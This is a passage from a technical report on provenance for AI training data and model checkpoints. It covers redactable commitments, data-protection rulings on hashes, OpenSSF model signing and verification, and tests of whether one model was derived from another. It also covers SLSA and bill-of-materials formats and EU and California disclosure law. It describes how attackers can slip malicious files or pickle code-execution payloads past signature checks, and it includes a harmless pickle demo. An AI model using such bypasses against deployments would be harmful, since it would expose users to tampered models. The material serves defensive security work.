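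Sharma also acknowledges a serious gap in the protocol. The trainer commits to the data twice, once by column for the training proof and once by row for the lookups, and nothing ensures that the two commitments contain the same data. A dishonest trainer could apparently train on the stolen records and commit to harmless ones for the lookups. Changing one digit in each stolen record should also defeat the matching. And since the same record must give the same lookup key in both datasets, the keys seem open to guessing, much like unsalted hashes. The thesis shows that private matching can be efficient, but a dishonest trainer could probably still evade it.

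### Removal as a way to destroy evidence

A trainer can also use private removal to hide misconduct. Suppose it finds 40 pirated books and 10 poisoned documents in the corpus and deletes them along with 250 documents that people asked it to withdraw. The supplier's signature still verifies, and outsiders can't tell the 50 pirated or poisoned documents from the 250 withdrawn on request. With a transparent scheme, they wouldn't know that the trainer had removed anything.

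The trainer's own account can't settle this, because a dishonest trainer would lie. But Meiklejohn and colleagues note that even an honest publisher may not want to reveal everything about its training data. The evidence therefore has to be reliable even if the trainer lies, without requiring an honest trainer to disclose everything.

The trainer can set the rules for removal in advance by writing a policy that lists the permitted reasons and who must approve each removal, and including the policy's hash in the signed statement for version 1. It then can't invent a convenient reason after a lawsuit begins. It can still record the wrong reason for removing a pirated book, so somebody needs to check the recorded reasons.

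The trainer can also publish signed counts by reason:

| Reason for removal | Documents |
|---|---|
| Request about personal data | 212 |
| Copyright claim | 71 |
| Suspected poisoning | 17 |

An auditor can open all 300 commitments and check the labels in a few days. For larger removals, a random sample is enough. If the trainer has mislabeled 1% of 10,000 removed documents, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabeled document. The trainer should merge very small counts before publishing them, because a count of one under "court order" may identify the case.

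The third safeguard is a sealed copy. Before deleting the 300 documents, the trainer encrypts them together with their salts and gives the encrypted copy to an auditor, who first confirms that the documents match the commitments. The key can be split so that the auditor and a regulator must cooperate to open the copy. This preserves the most evidence but fits badly with a request for erasure, since the data still exists in encrypted form. Some material, such as child abuse images, is illegal to keep at all.

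A better compromise for most documents is to seal only the salts, which take up 4,800 bytes. A publisher who believes the trainer deleted its book can bring its own copy to the auditor, who hashes it with the sealed salts and looks for a match, so the auditor never has to store the book. This works only if the publisher has the exact text, and it won't expose poisoned documents that nobody else kept. Keeping a sealed copy of those documents seems justified, because they are evidence of an attack and often contain no personal data.

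### How regulators treat hashes of personal data

In the EU, a hash of personal data is usually still personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, set this out in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026). The guidelines apply to blockchains, but a public log of corpus versions raises the same problem, because its operator can't delete an old entry without detection.

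The EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data, and generally considers unsalted hashes insufficient protection on a public blockchain. It says that deleting the salt should make the hash unlinkable to the original, provided that the salt was well chosen and never leaked, and that nobody has broken the algorithm. It goes further for perfectly hiding commitments such as Pedersen's, calling the remaining commitment "useless" once the data and the random value are deleted, because nobody can recover or even recognize the data. An anonymized entry may then stay on the chain so that others can verify the rest, which is the role of the 300 gaps.

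This is encouraging for redactable signatures but not an approval of them. Some respondents to the public consultation asked the EDPB to recognize specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant, and it declined (EDPB, 2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the guidelines advise against recording personal data on a chain, even in hashed form, because later erasure requests are hard to carry out. A trainer would be safer publishing only the root and giving the individual hashes to buyers and auditors.

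Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who has it. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another, as *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) explains. A trainer that keeps the salts therefore has personal data, as does an auditor with sealed salts, while a buyer who can't obtain them may not. The auditor should have a fixed date for destroying the salts.

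A contract in which buyers promise not to guess would not be enough to make the hashes anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, treats contractual terms only as a complement to technical measures. It also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, and recommends reassessing the risk periodically because re-identification tends to get easier. MLex reports that the European Commission has proposed a definition of personal data that could narrow the law's scope, and that the EDPB strongly urged member states not to adopt it.

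The FTC takes a similar view of hashes in the United States. DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) quotes a July 2024 post in which the agency wrote that hashes "can still be used to identify users" and that companies should not claim otherwise. A trainer that publishes unsalted hashes of the 300 documents and calls them anonymized would be making that claim.

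## Signing a checkpoint and verifying it before use

A buyer who downloads the 140 GB checkpoint needs to know that its 30 files are the ones the trainer released. The main open format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Google (2025), together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025. The file format followed as a separate specification in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al.) describes the format as independent of any one implementation, so programmers can write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

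### From 30 files to one signature

Suppose that 28 of the files hold the weights, at 5 GB each, and the other two hold the model's settings and its tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The signing tool covers all 30 with one signature:

1. It hashes every file. It can split large files into pieces so that several processor cores work at once.
2. It lists the path and hash of each file or piece in a manifest. The manifest has a canonical form, so the same files always give the same list.
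3. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard layout for attestations that also records what kind of claim this is.
4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a bundle in the format of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

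```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
    public key, or certificate, or certificate and log entry
    envelope
        signature
        in-toto statement
            type of claim: model signature, version 1.0
            config.json          hash
            tokenizer.json       hash
            weights-01-of-28     hash
            ... 27 more files
```

The bundle is a separate file, so the trainer doesn't have to alter the weights to sign them. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers this to storing signatures inside the model files, because embedding them would require developers to adapt every new model format.

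The whole procedure also works on a folder with two tiny files:

```
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
mkdir demo
echo weights > demo/weights.bin
echo settings > demo/config.json
openssl genpkey -algorithm EC -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 -out key.priv
openssl pkey -in key.priv -pubout -out key.pub
model_signing sign key demo --private_key key.priv --signature demo.sig
model_signing verify key demo --signature demo.sig --public_key key.pub
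rm demo/config.json
model_signing verify key demo --signature demo.sig --public_key key.pub
```

The first check succeeds, but the second fails because a file is missing, even though the weights haven't changed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows the same failure on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2.

### How long hashing takes

Signing the manifest is almost instant, so nearly all the time goes into hashing. *add shard benchmark experiment* (Schrock, 2025) timed the hashing of Llama 3.1 405B, whose files take up 2.2 TB. Hashing took about 32 minutes whatever the size of the pieces, because the disk's read speed was the limit. At that rate of 1.1 GB per second, the 140 GB checkpoint would take about two minutes.

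Piece size has more effect on the size of the manifest. The manifest for the Llama model was roughly 700 MB with 1 MB pieces and about 0.5 MB with 2 GB pieces. Very large pieces can be slow for smaller models because they leave some processor cores idle. Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, took 1.6 seconds with 2 GB pieces and 7.3 seconds with 10 GB pieces.

These were fast machines. In an older Sigstore benchmark, a small server with two virtual processors took about two minutes for the same 14 GB, which suggests about 20 minutes for the hypothetical checkpoint. That delay is acceptable for a model that a buyer loads once a month but a nuisance for one that restarts every hour.

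### Choosing how to sign

The simplest option is a long-lived key. The trainer creates a key pair once and gives buyers the public key. This requires no other organization, but a thief who copies the private key can sign as the trainer until every buyer stops accepting signatures made with it. Keeping the private key in a hardware device makes theft harder, and the library has supported this since version 1.1.

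A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company. Buyers who trust the authority can accept the trainer's next key without obtaining it separately. A company can also sign its own certificate, but this gives a stranger little more assurance than a bare key. Red Hat notes that many organizations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

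Sigstore takes away the need to store a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure:

1. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as one from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated release process can use an identity of its own.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity. It is valid just long enough to sign one model.
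3. The tool signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
4. The trainer publishes the bundle, which includes proof of the log entry.

The certificate soon expires, but the log entry shows that the signer used it while it was valid, so buyers can still verify the signature.

The developers recommend Sigstore as the default. Its main weakness is that anyone who takes over the account or the release process can obtain a genuine signature, as the attackers in the TanStack case did. The public log also reveals who signed something and when, which a trainer may not want for unreleased models. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a company can run a private instance instead.

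| Method | What the buyer must know in advance | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The trainer's public key | The private key |
| Certificate | The authority's certificate and the trainer's name | The private key, or the authority |
| Sigstore | The signer's account and login provider | The account, the release process, or the login provider |

Sigstore with an identity that belongs to the release process seems the best choice for the hypothetical trainer. An employee's personal account would be worse, because buyers would have to change their policies when that person left. A company that already runs a certificate authority has less reason to switch to Sigstore.

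### What the buyer checks, in order

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that buyers check the signer's identity before the files. In full, the procedure is:

1. Compare the identity in the bundle with a written policy that names the accepted signer for this model. For Sigstore, compare the login provider as well as the account.
2. Verify the signature on the statement, and verify that the key belongs to that identity.
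3. Hash all 30 files and compare the results with the manifest. Reject the model if any file has changed, is missing or is not on the list.
4. Apply the rest of the policy, such as the expected version and the permitted file formats.
5. Repeat the checks just before loading the model into memory.

Checking the identity first saves work, since a buyer can reject a stranger's model in milliseconds instead of hashing 140 GB. But the identity is unproven until the second step succeeds, because anyone can write the trainer's name in a file.

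### How a bad model can still get through

An attacker who can't change a signed file may still be able to add a new file to the model's folder. Verification normally fails in that case because the folder no longer matches the manifest. But Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, added in version 1.1, to ignore files that aren't in the manifest, which is convenient for people who keep logs next to a model. With this option on, an attacker could add a script that the loading program runs, and verification would still succeed. Since version 1.1, the tool also skips any paths that the signer excluded. Buyers should therefore inspect the list of skipped paths and load only the files in the manifest.

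A signed file can also be dangerous in itself. Many older models use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can contain instructions to run when someone opens the file. This harmless example prints "this code ran", although it only saves an object and loads it again:

```
python3 -c "
import pickle, os
class Model:
    def __reduce__(self): return os.system, ('echo this code ran',)
pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(Model()))"
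```

If the trainer signs a pickle file containing malicious code, every hash still matches and the signature still verifies, so the policy has to exclude pickle files. The usual replacement is safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers. Hubs often offer the same model in both formats, and the manifest lets a buyer verify the safetensors files on their own.

Users can easily accept the wrong identity because the tool reports success for any valid signature from the identity it was given. A script that gives the tool the identity listed in the downloaded bundle will accept a valid signature from anyone. On an OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the signing project, said that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that the name alone proves nothing. All of these accounts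 could sign their uploads, and each signature would pass verification against the identity of the account that made it.

A signature check can miss tampering if the certificate comes from the same source as the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from its model catalog, which also supplies the model and the signature. Someone who controlled the catalog could presumably replace all three. Users can avoid this by getting the certificate once, confirming it through another channel, and keeping their own copy.

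An attacker may also swap the files after the buyer has checked them. Suppose the buyer verifies the checkpoint on Monday, stores it on a shared disk and loads it on Friday. Unless the buyer checks again, the only symptom of a change made in between may be odd behavior from the model. Storage that nobody can modify helps. Otherwise, the loading program should hash the same bytes that it puts into memory, because an attacker could swap the files during even a short gap between checking and loading.

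*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) closes most of this gap by hashing the weights once they are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Gan and Ghodsi argue that ordinary hashing is too slow to repeat before every use. GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a conventional processor. Their method divides the weights into blocks, which the GPU hashes in parallel, then combines the results with a Merkle tree or by adding them up. Because addition gives the same sum in any order, each hash must include its block's position, or an attacker could rearrange the blocks unnoticed.

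Their system was up to 269 times faster than a conventional processor. The advantage would probably be smaller against a processor that also hashes pieces in parallel, since Schrock needed under two seconds for Falcon-7B, a much larger model. A stronger reason for their approach is that some data centers now copy models from storage straight to the GPU, so checking them on a conventional processor would require an extra copy.

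The most common failure is probably that nobody checks the signature. A related mistake is writing a script that verifies a signature only if it finds one, since an attacker can then avoid the check by deleting the signature file. The verification software can also be faulty. In version 1.0 of the signing tool, the command-line program reported success to other programs even when verification had failed, so a deployment script that relied on this result would have accepted altered weights. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. Buyers can catch such faults by regularly running a deliberately altered copy of the checkpoint through their own deployment process and confirming that the process rejects it.

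### Fine-tuned, quantized and converted models

Companies often change a model before using it. They fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer bits to shrink it. Either change gives the weight files new hashes, and so does converting them to another format, even if the weights stay the same. The trainer's signature then fails to verify on a legitimate derivative, just as it would on a sabotaged copy.

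Whoever makes the derivative should verify the parent first, then sign the result and state where it came from. A useful statement would include:

- the hash of the entire parent model, rather than its name
- the identity that signed the parent
- the operation, such as fine-tuning or quantization
- the hash of the program and its settings
- the hashes of the new files

securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a version of the tool maintained by a Red Hat project, describes a command that computes a single hash for a whole model. With such links, a buyer can follow a quantized model back to the trainer's checkpoint. A recall of a poisoned checkpoint can then reach its signed derivatives too.

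The link is only a claim by whoever signed it. A company could name a respected parent and release a model that wasn't derived from it. For quantization, the buyer can often test the claim by running the same quantization program on the parent and comparing hashes, provided the program gives identical output each time. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, but Gan and Ghodsi offer a partial check by hashing each layer separately. If the company claims to have changed only the last four layers, the hashes of the other layers should still match the parent's.

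The current OMS format allows only one kind of claim per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of signature files. Maruseac said that version 2 should hold all the claims in one file, including statements such as "B is a quantization of A". One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line. He pointed out that someone could then delete a line. The remaining signatures would still verify, so a seller could remove an embarrassing test result unnoticed. Buyers would need to specify which statements they expect.

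### Testing where an unsigned model came from

Many derivative models have no signature, and a company that copied a model in violation of its licence has good reason not to name the parent model. Statistical tests can sometimes still establish that one model was derived from another.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare the weights of two models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components that compute one number each. Their order is arbitrary, because a developer could renumber them without changing the model's output. Random starting weights determine which unit takes on which role, and fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in place. The researchers therefore match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. With eight units, the result might look like this:

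```
units in model A              1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
matches in a fine-tune of A   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
matches in an unrelated model 6 3 8 1 5 2 7 4
```

An unrelated model would produce the numbers in perfect order only once in 40,320 cases (8!). With thousands of units, a clear ordering is overwhelming evidence that the models are related, even if the ordering is imperfect. The test reports a p-value, the probability of an ordering at least this clear if the models were unrelated.

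Among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

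A copier can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test around two weight matrices that work together in each layer. A copier who shuffles one must shuffle the other the same way, or the model stops working. The test matches the units twice, once with each matrix, and checks whether the two results agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs. It still recognized a derivative after the researchers retrained one of these components from scratch, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

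Neither version shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Both also miss a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs, because its starting weights are independent. A signed and dated manifest can help establish which model came first by showing that the trainer had one model's weights before the other model appeared.

If the suspect model is available only through an online service, the trainer can't inspect its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data instead. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. The trainer takes a sample of its training text, measures how well the suspect model predicts each passage, and compares the scores with the passages' positions in the training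 run. If the trainer shuffled its data at random, an independently trained model's scores should not correlate with those positions.

Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so evading the test came with a loss of quality. The tests used 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. The tests can work even when the service returns only text, because the trainer can estimate the probabilities from the answers.

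The correlations are between 0.001 and 0.1, so detecting them takes a lot of text. If the hypothetical trainer tests one passage from each of its 1,048,576 documents, a correlation of 0.01 would arise by chance less than once in 10^24 trials, but a correlation of 0.001 would arise about 15% of the time, too often to prove anything.

The method also revealed an apparent error in the published documentation for a widely used Pythia model. The documentation states that EleutherAI trained the model on a deduplicated corpus, but the test indicated that EleutherAI used the version with duplicates (p = 10^-60).

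Outsiders need a reason to believe the trainer's account of the order of its training data. A dishonest accuser could get a very low p-value against any model by sorting its documents by how well that model predicts them and presenting the result as its training order. The trainer can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the order before it releases the checkpoint. It would still have to reveal some training text to let others repeat the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a part that isn't sensitive, such as the Wikipedia articles and their relative order.

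They also tried to identify a model from its writing alone. Their more sensitive method repeats the last part of the original model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In experiments with very small models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data. It also takes a lot of computation, so for now it seems better suited to deciding whether to investigate a suspicion than to proving a case in court.

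### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, and it says it was the first major model hub to do so. One example is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, close in size to the hypothetical checkpoint. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these weights, but not whether they match Meta's original.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. This takes no effort from the user, which should help adoption. However, the signature can't reveal changes made before the upload. The site would also confirm the uploader's identity, so an attacker who controlled it could probably sign in anyone's name. Both problems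 are avoided if the trainer signs the model at the end of training, using an identity confirmed by a separate service.

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, does not appear to have built OMS into its uploads or downloads, but developers can place a signature file next to their model and users can check the signature. Red Hat offers its own edition of the signing tool, which was still labeled a "Tech Preview" on the Python package index in April (PyPI, 2026).

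The large AI laboratories have helped develop model signing more than they have visibly used it. Google helped write the library, and an Anthropic employee co-chaired the Coalition for Secure AI's technical steering committee. But Meta, OpenAI and the leading Chinese laboratories appear not to have publicly committed to signing all their open-weight models in this format. Customers who use a model only through an online service can't check such a signature, because they never receive the files they would need to hash.

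Maruseac would like machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX to verify models automatically and refuse to load any that fail. He also wants signing support in tools such as Ollama, which download a model in the background the first time a user runs it. These changes would protect people who never verify models themselves, provided that someone has configured the software with the expected signer's identity.

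## Choosing a provenance standard and meeting disclosure law

The signature on the 140 GB checkpoint shows who released it, but not how they made it. A provenance record identifies the corpus, code and settings they used. Several standards define formats for such records, and the trainer can compare them by what each format includes, who signs the record, whether a buyer can check the data against it, and whether the trainer can withhold parts of it.

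### Build provenance

SLSA's build provenance, which uses in-toto's format for signed statements, is the closest fit for a training run. Google suggested in 2023 that developers could treat training as a "build", like the step that turns source code into a program. The record lists the finished files, the inputs, the process and the service that ran the job (the build platform). The platform writes and signs the record, so others don't have to trust the developer to describe the job accurately.

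SLSA grades builds on three levels. Level 1 requires a provenance record, level 2 requires a hosted platform to sign it, and level 3 also requires the platform to keep its signing key out of reach of the developer's own code. The current version, 1.2, from November 2025, added a separate set of levels for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025). Another set, for detecting tampering with the build machines, is still a draft.

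For models, the weak point is the list of inputs. SLSA distinguishes external parameters, which the platform's user chooses, from dependencies, which are the files the job fetches. Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters but only a best-effort list of dependencies. A corpus is a dependency, so a run could qualify for level 3 even if its training script downloaded a second corpus that is missing from the record. The trainer can narrow this gap by naming the corpus as an external parameter and cutting the training machines off from the internet.

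A dishonest trainer is a bigger problem, because SLSA does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. If the trainer owns the cluster, it also controls the platform that signs the provenance, so Level 3 offers some protection against a rogue employee but none against the company itself.

### A record for the checkpoint

This shortened record for the hypothetical checkpoint uses SLSA's field names. C1, R1, K1, S1 and T1 stand for full hashes. The right-hand column shows what a buyer can check without relying on the trainer's claims.

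```
FIELD                                VALUE                   CHECK ALONE?
subject
  checkpoint manifest, 30 files      sha256: C1              yes
buildDefinition
  buildType                          pretraining, v1         no
  externalParameters
    corpus                           corpus version 1        no
    settings                         settings-70b.yaml       no
  resolvedDependencies
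    corpus version 1                 merkleRoot: R1          with the corpus
    training code                    gitCommit: K1           with the code
    settings-70b.yaml                sha256: S1              with the file
runDetails
  builder.id                         trainer's cluster 2     no
  startedOn                          2026-03-02T08:00:00Z    no
  finishedOn                         2026-03-09T17:30:00Z    no
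  byproducts
    training transcript              sha256: T1              with the transcript
signature                            key of cluster 2        yes
```

A buyer with the corpus can rebuild the tree and confirm that its root is R1, and a buyer with the code can confirm the commit. But both must still trust the signer's claim that running this code on this corpus produced this checkpoint.

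The signer also supplies the dates without proof, although a transparency log can set a latest possible date for each item. If the trainer logged R1 on 1 March and this record on 10 March, the buyer knows that the trainer had fixed the corpus by the first date and the checkpoint by the second. The training could have happened earlier.

SLSA tells buyers to accept only specific pairs of signer and platform, and advises them to reject any external parameter they don't recognize. An unexplained field called "extra_data" would be a good reason to refuse the model. SLSA also recommends moving settings into a file, so that the buyer can compare one hash instead of dozens of separate values.

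The root in this record must stay R1 even after the trainer withdraws the 300 documents, because the trainer used version 1 to train the checkpoint. If the trainer retrains on version 2, the new checkpoint needs a new record with the root R2.

### Having someone else run the training

One way to make the signer more credible is to have a third party sign instead of the developer. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that trains models for developers and signs the records with its own key. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot log in to the machines or run code on them. The platform trains the model in a closed container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and produces a signed in-toto record and a signed list of components.

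Writing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, while training took from 13 seconds for 5 passes over the data to 231 seconds for 100, so the overhead fell from 3% to under 0.2%. The test used small models on a consumer graphics card and varied only the number of passes, which shouldn't change the size of the files to be hashed, so little can be inferred from it about larger checkpoints. Hashing 140 GB would take minutes, but that is still negligible compared with the time it takes to train a large model.

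The platform's main drawback is that it accepts only a few approved kinds of job, classification and regression with the TensorFlow library, because a developer who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept that is not ready for production. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. A leading AI company seems unlikely to hand its corpus and training code to such a platform voluntarily, though a smaller company that already rents its computing power might. The platform also records poisoned data as accurately as clean data.

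### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the safety standards that make the label credible. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both cover AI.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. According to SPDX's documentation, the AI profile includes a model's type, limitations and energy consumption. Draft text from OMG, an industry standards body, lists names, versions, sources and licences for the dataset profile. A relationship called "trainedOn" connects a model to its training data.

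SPDX announced a release candidate for the next version, 3.1, in January, and the final version appears not to be out yet. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that it updates both profiles and increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. Version 3.0 is also becoming an international standard. ISO is consulting its national members on a draft, *SPDX Specification V3.0*, which will replace the 2021 edition.

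CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard in December 2025, with machine-learning models in its scope. The CycloneDX project planned to release version 2.0 this autumn and expected Ecma's approval in December. The new version records the evidence for every conclusion, a level of confidence and the name of whoever reached it. A single document could include both a supplier's claim that a dataset contains no personal data and an auditor's disagreement. That would suit training data well, because many claims about it are matters of judgment.

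Anyone can write a bill of materials in either format, and its hashes cover only what the author includes. Automatic generation doesn't solve this. Vandendriessche and colleagues discuss ALOHA, a tool that builds such lists from a model's Hugging Face page. ALOHA can't detect a dataset that the uploader left out.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter design in which every part has its own signed and versioned description. Each dataset's description includes its hash, source, licence and time of access. A "data pack" groups the datasets used in one run, and other signed objects describe the training code, the settings and the weights. Since the objects refer to one another, a developer who learns of a security flaw in a library can find every model trained with that library.

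Safronov and colleagues rate their design above SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on all four tasks they compare, but the gap is smaller than it looks. They say that SPDX has no specific structure for datasets, but version 3.0 has a dataset profile. They also say that CycloneDX doesn't cryptographically link data and weights to the information about them, but Vandendriessche and colleagues put hashes and a signature into a CycloneDX file. The "poisoning detection" in Safronov and colleagues' table detects only changes made after someone signed the data.

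Signing each part separately is still a good idea. The model-signing format may move in the same direction, since OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI to add training data sources and the hardware used (OpenSSF, 2025).

### Withholding parts of a record

A trainer may be willing to publish the corpus root but not the names of its suppliers. SLSA, SPDX and CycloneDX have no standard way to remove a field while keeping the signature valid, so the trainer would have to sign a second, shorter record. Two other standards allow removal by signing hashes of the fields instead of the fields themselves.

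C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a format for recording the history of a single file, usually a photo or video. As Balan and colleagues describe it, a C2PA manifest contains assertions, such as who made the image, when, and from which earlier files. The camera or editing program signs a claim that covers the assertions, and a hash ties the manifest to the file. The specification is now in version 2.x.

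Suppose a news agency wants to remove the location from a photo's manifest to protect a source. The signed claim holds only the hash of the location assertion, so the agency can delete the assertion without invalidating the photographer's signature. It then adds its own signed claim listing the assertion as redacted, so readers can see that something is missing and who removed it. The specification forbids redacting the record of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the file. It also lets the signer add a salt to each assertion so that readers can't guess the location from its hash.

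This redaction applies only to statements about a file, not to its content. Blurring a face changes the image, so the old hash no longer matches. An editing program can sign the new version, but Balan and colleagues point out that readers then have to trust the program. The same happens when a trainer extracts plain text from a web page or a PDF. C2PA is therefore more useful at collection, when the trainer can check the original file's manifest, including any assertion about whether the creator permits AI training, and store the result in the document's record.

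SD-JWT, which the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, published as RFC 9901 in November 2025, works for any set of named fields. It was designed for identity documents, so that someone can prove their age without revealing their address. The trainer could use it like this:

```
signed token      checkpoint: C1
                  corpus root: R1
                  hidden fields: h1, h2

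disclosure 1      [salt, "supplier", "Example Archive Ltd"]     hash: h1
disclosure 2      [salt, "licence fee", "240,000 EUR"]          hash: h2
```

A buyer receives only the signed token. A regulator also receives disclosure 1, hashes it, and finds h1 in the token. The trainer can add random decoy hashes so that nobody can count the hidden fields. Since the trainer decides what to reveal, a buyer who needs to know the supplier has to refuse any token without that disclosure.

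Such a token should represent the corpus by its Merkle root alone, which keeps the token small. Listing a hash for each of 1,048,576 documents would make it 48 MB, at 46 bytes per hash in this text format.

### The IETF's work on supply chains

The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is standardizing how to publish signed statements in any format. The trainer sends a signed statement to a transparency service, which checks it against its registration rules and adds it to a log. The service returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. A buyer can verify the trainer's signature and the receipt offline. The trainer can also register only the hash of a record and show the record itself to selected readers. In 2025, the IETF's steering group approved the architecture for publication.

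A separate proposal deals with AI models specifically. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes a chain of five signed records, each containing the hash of the one before:

1. the training corpus, with its Merkle root
2. the weights
3. a quantized version, if there is one
4. the deployment on a server
5. each answer that the model gives

The last two would help customers who use a model only through an online service. But the provider holds the signing key, so it could run a cheaper model and include the better model's hash in the signed answers. Preventing this depends on the secure-hardware evidence in the deployment record.

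The corpus record has weaknesses too. Sharif hashes documents without salts, so someone who guesses a document's contents can confirm the guess by hashing it. Fields such as "all_licensed: true" are only assertions. The draft also doesn't require the trainer to sign the corpus record before training begins.

The document has no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one has a single author, who works at a security company. Its file name begins with "draft-sharif" rather than "draft-ietf", which means no working group has adopted it. The "Standards Track" label on its first page indicates only the author's intention. Drafts lapse after six months, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. It is useful as a sketch of how the records could fit together, but a contract shouldn't require compliance with it.

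### Which formats to use

| Format | What it records | Who signs | Can a buyer check the data against it? | Can the trainer withhold parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | How one run turned inputs into files | The build platform | Yes, for every input with a hash | No |
| SPDX | Components, licences and relationships | Whoever compiles it | Where the author included hashes | No |
| CycloneDX | Components, licences and supporting evidence | Whoever compiles it | Where the author included hashes | No |
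| C2PA | The origin and edits of one file | The camera, program or publisher | Yes, for the exact file | Yes, most assertions |
| SD-JWT | Any named fields | The issuer | If a field contains a hash | Yes, any field the issuer made removable |
| SCITT | That a service registered a statement | The issuer and the service | Depends on the statement | Yes, by registering only a hash |

These formats mostly complement each other. The hypothetical trainer should use SLSA provenance as the main record, add a bill of materials for sources and licences, and publish both in a log. The choice between SPDX and CycloneDX matters less than whether customers' tools can read the result. SD-JWT is worth the extra work only if the trainer needs to hide some fields.

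### What disclosure law requires

Two laws already require developers to publish information about their training data. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

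The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must name large public datasets, the crawlers used and the period of collection, but they do not have to list individual works. For crawled data, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The template is too coarse to show a small withdrawal. It has three bands for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the hypothetical corpus has about 1.8 billion tokens. The 300 withdrawn documents contain half a million of them. Unless their removal changed the list of domains, the summaries of version 1 and version 2 would have the same figures.

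California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, with exceptions for certain uses such as security and national defense. Developers must post documentation on their website, and post it again before releasing a substantially modified version. The law lists twelve items, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
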